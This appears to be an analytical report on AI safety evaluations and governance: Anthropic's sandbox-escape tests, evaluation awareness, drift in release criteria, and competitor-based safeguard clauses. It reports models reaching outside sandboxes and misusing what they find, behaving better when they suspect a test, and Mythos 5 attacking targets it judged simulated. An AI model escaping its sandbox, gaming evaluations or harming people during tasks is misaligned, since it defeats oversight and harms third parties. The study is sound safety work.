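Two weeks later, Anthropic published results from a related test, Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something helpful just outside. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it when no reasonable reading of the task allows it.

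The rate depends heavily on which event is counted. Faisal reports that Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%. Under a 5% limit, all of them would pass if only misuse counted but fail if reaching outside also counted. Mythos 5 misused outside material in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1, the direct predecessor of Mythos 5.2, did so in 12.7%, so the misuse rate in this test fell sharply with each of the two new versions.

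A model's instructions affect its test results as much as the model itself does. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models tested. Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed the rate by at most 6 points. A developer that reworded its prompts between two releases could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for an improvement in the model.

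Anthropic also tried three safeguards together: stating the sandbox's rules, giving the model a tool for reporting weaknesses, and checking its actions before they ran. 杨 reports that misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. With these safeguards, the worst model in the test had a lower misuse rate than the newest ones without them. A firm choosing an agent should therefore compare complete systems, set up as it would use them. 杨 also reports Anthropic's caution that these rates are not the probability of misuse in real use.

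### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, then repeated it with an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is relevant to the sandbox figures because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

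Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios and then breaks the rules only f times as often as it otherwise would. If u is its rate when it suspects nothing, then

measured rate = u × (1 − s + s × f).

In peralice's experiment, f was about 0.2 for Fable 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that when Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during a behavioural audit, awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. If s = 0.43 and f = 0.2, a measured rate of 3.1% would correspond to 4.7% among models that don't suspect a test. If s = 0.9, it would correspond to 11%. Both figures are only illustrative, because s and f come from other tests. Even so, they suggest that Mythos 5.2 is far better than Mythos 5 and that its tiny lead over Opus 5.5 may not be real.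 Anthropic could replace these guesses with measurements, and cheema complains that the company's system card estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect of test awareness.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice evaluations. This doubt applies mainly to good results. When AISI re-created its incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was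 real.

Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rate is per completion in ordinary work, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate per tempting scenario. It also omits any such actions the monitors missed.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer releases a new model whenever its violation rate is at most 10% above that of the model before. If the first model's rate is r₀, the second's can be 1.1 × r₀, the third's 1.1 × 1.1 × r₀, and after n further releases

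rₙ ≤ 1.1ⁿ × r₀.

If each release can be up to 10% worse than the last, the limit after ten releases is 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6, times the original rate. A rate of 3.1% could therefore rise to 8.0%. With steps of 5% the multiple is 1.6, and with steps of 20% it is 6.2. A fixed margin in percentage points adds up more slowly because it doesn't compound, so ten steps of 0.31 points raise the rate from 3.1% to 6.2%. Performance can decline in the same way in safe policy improvement for robots if each new policy is as much worse than the last as the margin allows.

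Anthropic released two successors to Mythos 5 in five months. At that pace, ten releases would take only about two years.

The formula gives the most that the rule permits, which may be far from what happens. Anthropic's rates of sandbox misuse, for example, fell from release to release. Dangerous capabilities are more likely to increase, because developers are trying to make their models more able and some of that ability is useful for harm. In an exercise with biologists, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the new model did not cross the next biological threshold, but asks what number would have, and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a release that goes too far.

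Risk can also grow while the violation rate stays constant. *Overview*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports Anthropic's argument that a more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If violations become 10% rarer but twice as harmful, the risk rises by 80%.

### Steps too small to see

A test with 1,800 scenarios would usually miss a 10% increase in the true rate. If the rate rises from 3.1% to 3.4%, the chance of finding a statistically significant increase (one-sided, at the 5% level) is only about 13%. In 30% of such comparisons, the worse model would score at least as well as the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the developer would need about 40,000 scenarios for each model.

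When a test is small, the developer's choice of burden of proof largely decides whether a new model is released. If the release goes ahead unless the test proves the new model worse, nearly every model that is 10% worse than the old one will pass. If the developer must instead prove that the new model is no more than 10% worse, even a model exactly as safe as the old one would need almost 40,000 test scenarios for an 80% chance of passing.

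The total change over ten steps is easy to detect, since the same 1,800 scenarios would almost certainly distinguish a model at 8.0% from one at 3.1%. Testing the first model again alongside the tenth is therefore a safeguard that takes little extra work, provided the developer has kept the old model and the test still works on the new one.

### Drugs and hip implants

Medical regulators have faced the same problem for decades. When a good treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by no more than a set margin. If each new drug becomes the comparator for the next, drugs can get steadily worse, which statisticians call biocreep. Suppose the existing drug cures 80% of patients, a placebo cures 50%, and the margin is 10 points. If each new drug is 9 points worse than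 the last, cure rates fall to 71%, 62% and then 53%, so the third drug passes its trial despite being only 3 points better than a placebo.

Biocreep is the gradual loss of effectiveness that can occur when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. Evidence that it happens often is weak. In 2010 Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of non-inferiority trials, varying the quality of the new drugs, the choice of comparator and how stable the comparator's effect was. Biocreep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next. This exception matters for AI because an old model's published rate may not apply to a revised test, so developers should run the old model again on the new version.

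In the same year, Soonawala and colleagues pooled 170 published non-inferiority trials. Across 175 comparisons, the average ratio of outcomes between new and standard treatments was 0.994, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.978 to 1.010. New treatments were about as good as old ones on average, which is evidence against a general decline. However, each comparison covered only one step from an old treatment to a new one, and unsuccessful trials may have gone unpublished. The interval also does not exclude a loss of 1% or 2% per step, which would compound to roughly 10% to 20% after ten steps.

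A single small loss can also go undetected in every trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the antibiotic tigecycline based on non-inferiority trials. When it pooled 13 trials in 2010, it found that 4.0% of 3,788 patients on tigecycline had died, against 3.0% of 3,646 on other drugs. The adjusted difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.2. Trials with a few hundred patients each had little chance of detecting a difference that small.

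Under the American 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can usually sell a medical device without a clinical trial if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market by the same route, so these comparisons can form a long chain. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

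A study by Kadakia and colleagues (2023) is more informative than the case of one implant, which could be an exception. They looked up the predicates of 127 of the devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a recall of the same class, 6.4 times the proportion among matched devices without such a recall. This is good evidence that a chain of comparisons can pass on safety problems, but not that small losses of safety accumulate. A single serious flaw copied from one device to the next would produce the same pattern, as would a type of device that is dangerous in every version.

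### Before AI or after it

For misuse, the baseline has to cover the help that people could get elsewhere. Developers call the risk a model adds to this baseline its marginal risk. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen distinguish a pre-AI baseline from a post-AI baseline. The first leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, and the second includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies.

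With a post-AI baseline, which compares each new model with what is already available, including earlier models, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose an amateur has a 10% chance of completing some dangerous step without AI, and eight successive models each raise that chance by 5 percentage points. The eighth model adds only 5 points against a post-AI baseline, but the amateur's chance is now 50%, which is 40 points above the pre-AI baseline.

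The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls this "risk creep". According to its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compare their models with currently available tools, whereas Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model without safeguards. Some developers also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if rivals relaxed theirs.

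The Forum has objections to a fixed baseline too. It says such a baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed, and doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. The second objection is fair for misuse, because withholding help that everyone can already get prevents little harm. It is much weaker for a model's own violations, because an agent that steals a password harms the victim just as much when other companies' agents steal passwords too.

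Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable. Naming the baseline takes almost no effort, but reducing the total is harder because somebody has to add it up and decide how much is too much.

### The EU's reference models

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a reason to compare a new model with an old one, because it requires less of them if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* exempts such a model from evaluation by independent outsiders, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that its developer need not publish summaries of its safety documents.

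Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set the conditions separately for each severe risk. The reference model must meet all of these:

- It was on the market before the Code came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its risk was acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has the report.
- The developer knows its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards well enough, which the Code assumes for a company's own models.
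- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

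These conditions prevent the simplest form of drift, because a model that took the short route has not had the full assessment and so cannot become the reference for the next one. But any model on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without an assessment under the Code. American law made a similar exception for medical devices on sale before 1976, which became the first predicates.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the Code, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, shows that Opus is safe, and then has little left to do for the other two if it applies similar safeguards. Relying on the Opus result makes sense for dangerous knowledge, because a weaker model normally has less of it, but is riskier for behaviour. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Sonnet 5.5 used outside material in 5.1% of scenarios and the more capable Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, a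 gap too large to be explained by chance. Benchmarks of ability would not reveal this gap. The condition on known differences covers tendencies as well as abilities, but it only helps if the developer has tested for such differences.

### Stopping the drift

One way to compare the options is to start at 3.1% and assume each release is as bad as its rule allows. The 20% allowance and 5% ceiling are invented.

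| Rule | Highest rate for the tenth new release |
|---|---|
| At most 10% above the previous release | 8.0% |
| Fixed-date baseline: at most 10% above the original | 3.4% |
| Best so far: at most 10% above the lowest rate any release has achieved | 3.4%, or less if any release improves |
| Cumulative allowance: all deteriorations together at most 20% of the original rate | 3.7% |
| Absolute ceiling of 5%, alongside the rule on the previous release | 5.0% |

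A fixed-date baseline prevents small increases in risk from compounding and is easy to explain, but its quality depends on the date chosen. If Anthropic had fixed the baseline at Mythos 5, a later model could use outside material in 39% of scenarios and still pass. Old tests also become less reliable as models learn to recognise them or train on material that discusses them.

**Taking the best result so far as the reference** holds new models to earlier gains. After Mythos 5.2, a model at 39% would fail badly. But the best score may be partly luck. Suppose ten models all have a true rate of 3.1% and take the 1,800-scenario test. The lowest of their scores will be about 2.5% on average, and an equally safe eleventh model has only one chance in 11 of beating the lowest score. The developer therefore needs to allow for the margin of error or retest the record holder. It also has to decide what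 to do when one model holds the record for honesty and another for staying in its sandbox, since perhaps no single model has ever matched both records.

**A cumulative allowance** lets a developer accept a small deterioration in exchange for a benefit elsewhere, while keeping a running total. If later improvements restore the allowance, the rule is a fixed-date baseline with a wider margin. If they don't, the rule can block a model that is safer than the original. With a 20% allowance, for example, a rate that rose from 3.1% to 3.4%, fell to 2.5% and then rose to 2.8% would use up the allowance and still end below where it began. The allowance also works only for steps that the developer can measure, and a 10% step is usually too small to measure.

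**An absolute ceiling** limits the violation rate regardless of the number of releases or the previous model's rate. In the table, the rule that compares each model with the previous release would let the rate rise for five releases, to 4.99%, before the ceiling stopped it. A ceiling doesn't prevent a rise from 3.1% to 5%, so it works best together with a comparison. The developer also has to lower the ceiling if more capable models make each violation worse.

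Railway engineers use a further condition that would suit AI. According to *Use of reference system*, course notes on European railway rules, an existing system may serve as a reference only if it would still qualify for approval today. An AI developer could likewise ask, before each comparison, whether it would release the older model now. For Mythos 5, with its 39%, the answer should probably be no.

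## Measuring risk against competitors' models

A developer can also use a competitor's model as its baseline. If another company already offers a model that is equally dangerous and less well guarded, a new model seems to add little risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. It found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 took competitors' models into account.

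This baseline is odd by the standards of other industries. The reference system used to judge a French tramway must have a good safety record, whereas a competitor's AI model is used as a baseline because its safeguards are weak. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more people.

### The argument

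The case for relaxing safeguards, or for not adding stricter ones, has three premises:

1. Another developer has released a model that is just as dangerous and has weaker safeguards.
2. A careful company's own safeguards therefore barely reduce the total risk, because people who want to do harm can use the other model.
3. Strict safeguards cost time and money, and a careful company that falls behind loses its influence on how everyone else builds AI.

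The second premise is that the total risk from all developers' models is about the same whether the careful company keeps its safeguards or relaxes them. The argument does not depend on the size of that total.

The third premise matters most if the second is false. If relaxing the safeguards adds no risk, even a small saving justifies it, but if it adds risk, the company has to show that falling behind would add more.

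### What the clauses allow

Williams and colleagues quote the relevant passages from each framework as it stood in October 2025:

| Developer | Version | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | Can lower safeguards after a competitor's release |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | Could lower safeguards after a competitor's release, or shortly before it |
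| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security | Can lower protection against theft of the model |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Other models can keep a new one below the threshold |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Help beyond existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models" | Other models count when Microsoft rates a model's abilities |
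| Amazon | February 2025 | Help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Other models may count as existing tools |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and share information to back this up. The requirement to remain more protective still allows a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stopped 50%, OpenAI could go down to 51%. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI assesses the overall risk itself.

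Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. A competitor's release could then keep a new model below a threshold from the start, so the company would have no safeguards to lower and no reduction to announce.

Under Meta's wording, a model meets the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that if two models could each guide a terrorist through the same attack, neither meets the threshold, because the terrorist could use the other. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

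They compare the problem to a worker who spent time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly argue that precautions at that mine alone would not have saved the worker, but courts in some countries would still hold all five liable. A company that recognises a risk and then weakens its safeguards may be in an even worse legal position, since it can't claim the harm was unforeseeable.

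Google DeepMind's clause is the easiest to defend, because guarding a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) achieves little if a thief can download an equally capable model for free. Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice allows this reasoning for security when the comparison is with open models, but they find it less clear whether the Code allows it for other safeguards.

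### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a narrow clause of this kind. It let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it used the exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

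Apart from the exception, the policy set an absolute standard. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at acceptable levels, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not commit to carrying out the second list alone.

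Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. Now it starts with less strict ones and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Suppose two companies each promise to match the other's safeguards once they have strong evidence of them. The outcome depends on where they start, even though the conditions are identical. If both start strict, neither has a reason to change, but if both start lax, each can wait indefinitely for the other, although both would prefer to be strict together.

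Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, and it still commits to its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The main loss is in future security. The old policy would have required Anthropic to protect the weights of more capable models from theft by a hostile state, but this is now a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the change. It often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the future requirements might be impossible for a single company to meet; RAND, for example, has described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company said it could have made the future requirements loose enough to meet easily, but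 that this would have defeated their purpose.

### The duties that remain

The current version of the policy, from July 2026, still requires Anthropic to assess absolute risk. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report on the risk its models still pose after safeguards. It must acknowledge a significant risk in the report even if it believes its share of the industry's total risk is small.

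If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that elects some of the directors) must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

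These duties make the argument visible, but they don't limit the risk. The board and the trust could approve a report that described a very high total. The policy also sets out three situations involving competitors, and only the first two carry a duty to delay a model:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
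| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its expected future models. The first two situations could therefore arise soon.

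Neither situation is the one the argument is about, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The second situation requires good evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make its case, there would be only a 33% chance that all five could. One careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to delay. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, which leaves the choice to the company.

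### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect those models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for several years, or doing something equally drastic, such as releasing models only in very limited settings.

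Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone else to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work when the evidence was this unclear would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

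Karnofsky thinks the old policy also distorted Anthropic's judgement. The company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Rigid promises can also lead staff to follow the letter of a requirement they think unreasonable. Karnofsky would rather get the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". A company can use this principle to decide which safeguards to adopt first, but unlike ALARP, it doesn't define when the company may stop adding them.

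The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each has reason not to be careful alone. Karnofsky disagrees. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and thinks it implausible that the other developers would slow down too. If he is right, competitors will rarely or never all have strong safeguards, and the duty that applies when they do has little value.

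These are convincing reasons against a promise that Anthropic couldn't have kept, but weaker reasons for having so few unconditional promises. Williams and Freund suggest some that would have placed little burden on the company, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain level of capability.

### Reactions

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think being honest about this is better than keeping a promise and then invoking the exception. They also welcome the risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse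 to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. Most of the new reporting also relies on Anthropic to judge its own work.

They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Supporters can point out that the exception was always in the policy, but Karnofsky concedes that the policy could easily be read as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

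On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement by scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

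Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race. This criticism is central because a company can't excuse its own pace by pointing to competitors that are behind it, and those competitors can cite the leader's models when they relax their safeguards. Anthropic could answer that a lead of a few weeks gives it no time to be careful, and its policy requires a delay only when no competitor is close. But if every company in a closely matched group reasons this way, none of them will slow down.

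### When misuse risk stays the same

To use a competitor as an excuse for relaxing its safeguards, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If the company is 80% sure of each claim and the errors are independent, it will be right about all three only 51% of the time.

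Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can be even that confident. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't determined whether its own model had passed a threshold. Competitors may exaggerate their models' abilities in public, and they keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

Even with perfect information, misuse risk stays the same only if people who want to do harm know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together.

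Here is an invented example of the first two conditions. Each year 1,000 people ask company A's model for help with an attack, and its safeguards stop 950 of them. Company B has an equally capable model that helps anyone who asks. If q is the share of the 950 who know about B's model and can switch to it, then

extra people helped if A drops its safeguards = 950 × (1 − q).

If everyone knows about B's model and can switch to it, dropping A's safeguards doesn't increase the number of people who get help, so the safeguards are useless. If 80% know about B's model and three-quarters of those can switch, q is 60%. In that case, 620 people get help with A's safeguards in place and 1,000 get help without them. The increase is smaller than 10 people only if at least about 99% of the would-be attackers can find and use B's model.

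The most determined attackers are probably the most likely to find a competitor's less protected model, so a company's own safeguards may mainly stop less dangerous people. This makes the argument stronger for attacks that only a well-organised group could carry out. The argument can also be stronger if the competitor's model has public weights, because nobody can withdraw it. But Williams and colleagues note that running such a model may be harder than using a popular chatbot, which would weaken the argument. A competitor with a closed model can repair its safeguards within days, and any company that had copied its earlier, lower standard would then have the weakest safeguards.

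The condition on combining models is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two steps. B's model gives a 90% chance of success at the first and 20% at the second, while A's model gives 20% at the first and 90% at the second. An attacker with either model alone has an 18% chance of completing both steps, but an attacker who can use each model for the step it does better has an 81% chance.

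### Why accident and loss-of-control risks add up

The argument fails for most unintended harms. A person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot, or encouragement to commit suicide, did not seek out the least safe model, so the number of victims depends on how many people use each model.

Suppose weak safeguards lead to 10 serious incidents per million users a year and strong ones lead to one. Company B has 5 million users and weak safeguards, so it causes 50 incidents a year. Company A has 100 million users and strong safeguards, so it causes 100. If A copies B, A's total rises to 1,000 and the combined total rises from 150 to 1,050. A's strong safeguards therefore prevent 900 incidents a year, even though B's are weak.

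Loss of control works in a similar way. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and a second such model could double that. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one event is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%.

The second model adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk, almost the same as the 1 point it would add if the first didn't exist. With ten such models, the total would be 9.6%. If the second company has safeguards that cut its model's risk to 0.1%, the total for two models is 1.1%. Keeping those safeguards therefore cuts the total risk by nearly half, even though the other company does nothing to reduce its own model's risk.

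The calculation assumes that the models fail independently. If both had the same flaw and failed in exactly the same circumstances, the second would add nothing to the total risk. Complete overlap is unlikely, but some is plausible because developers use similar training methods. Interaction between models would instead make the total larger than the formula gives. Williams and colleagues mention that escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour.

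A competitor's release therefore justifies, at most, relaxing safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses applied to their thresholds more generally, although OpenAI's condition on overall risk should rule out most cases other than misuse if the company applies it honestly.

### The cost of falling behind

If relaxing safeguards does add risk, the argument depends on the third premise. Anthropic's policy says that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research that benefits everyone.

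This could be true, but the benefit would have to be large. Suppose a careless company's model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe if the careful company drops out. If the careful company stays, its own model adds a 1% risk. Staying lowers the total risk only if the careful company's influence cuts the careless company's risk by more than about half.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that this influence is strong and calls it a "race to the top". For example, new employees tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in those practices. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. This shows that companies copy each other, but it doesn't show that copying halves the risk.

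Companies may copy exceptions as well. Anthropic widened its clause about competitors in October 2024, Google DeepMind introduced one in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. The order doesn't prove that they copied one another, since all three faced the same commercial pressure.

Amodei admits that being ahead, which gives Anthropic more influence, also speeds up the whole field.

Slowing down may also do a developer less harm than the argument assumes. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, without waiting for other companies. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that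 day, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a disaster, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

Amodei presented this decision as voluntary, and none of Anthropic's three competitor situations seems to have forced it. The decision shows that a leading company can tolerate a six-week delay, but it is little evidence that one could tolerate the pause of several years that Karnofsky had in mind.

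### The race to the bottom

A race to the bottom begins when one company relaxes its safeguards and the others follow to avoid a disadvantage. Suppose safeguards cost each of two companies 10 units of profit. Each company's safeguards also prevent harm that would cost both companies 8 units each, for instance through lawsuits or new restrictions on the industry. A company that drops its safeguards saves 10 and loses 8, so it gains 2 whatever the other does. If both drop them, each saves 10 but loses 16 and ends up 6 worse off. The public, whose losses do not appear in either company's accounts, may suffer far more.

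Clauses about competitors make it easier for companies to lower their safety standards because the policy then permits what would otherwise breach it. As Williams and colleagues put it, the least responsible company can set the baseline for the industry. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, so its standards could fall only to just above that company's, but those could be very low.

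The race could even start by mistake. If A wrongly concludes that B's safeguards are weak and relaxes its own, B will then correctly observe that A's are weaker.

The decline can also be gradual, as it can be across a single developer's releases. If six companies each make one change that raises the total risk by 5%, the total rises by 34%, and no company is responsible for monitoring the total.

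### Who could set a shared limit

If a limit applied to every developer, a competitor's carelessness would no longer change what a company had to do, so the company could not use it as an excuse. Somebody would have to choose an acceptable total risk and divide it among developers, much as aviation authorities divided a total among 100 failure conditions. If the total were 1% and there were ten developers, each could have about 0.1%, and an eleventh developer would reduce everybody's share.

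The companies are badly placed to do this themselves. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026. But the endorsement isn't binding, and a company that kept to it while others didn't would be in the same position as before. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Even in 2023, when responsible scaling policies were new, one of their supporters argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that they were no substitute for regulation.

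In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic can act alone in giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but that common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress require the companies in democratic countries to act together. Some forms of this cooperation are legally difficult without government support. In November Amodei went further and asked for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improved to match.

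A shared rule can be much stricter than a voluntary one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a shared waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day period on its own.

A national law would stop the race only among the companies it covers. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a safety rule delayed American companies by more than that, the argument about careless competitors would apply again, this time to Chinese developers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants the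 United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's conditions were for major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Outside evaluators working inside each company could provide some of that verification. They could also tell a company whether its competitor's safeguards are weaker, which it currently has to guess.
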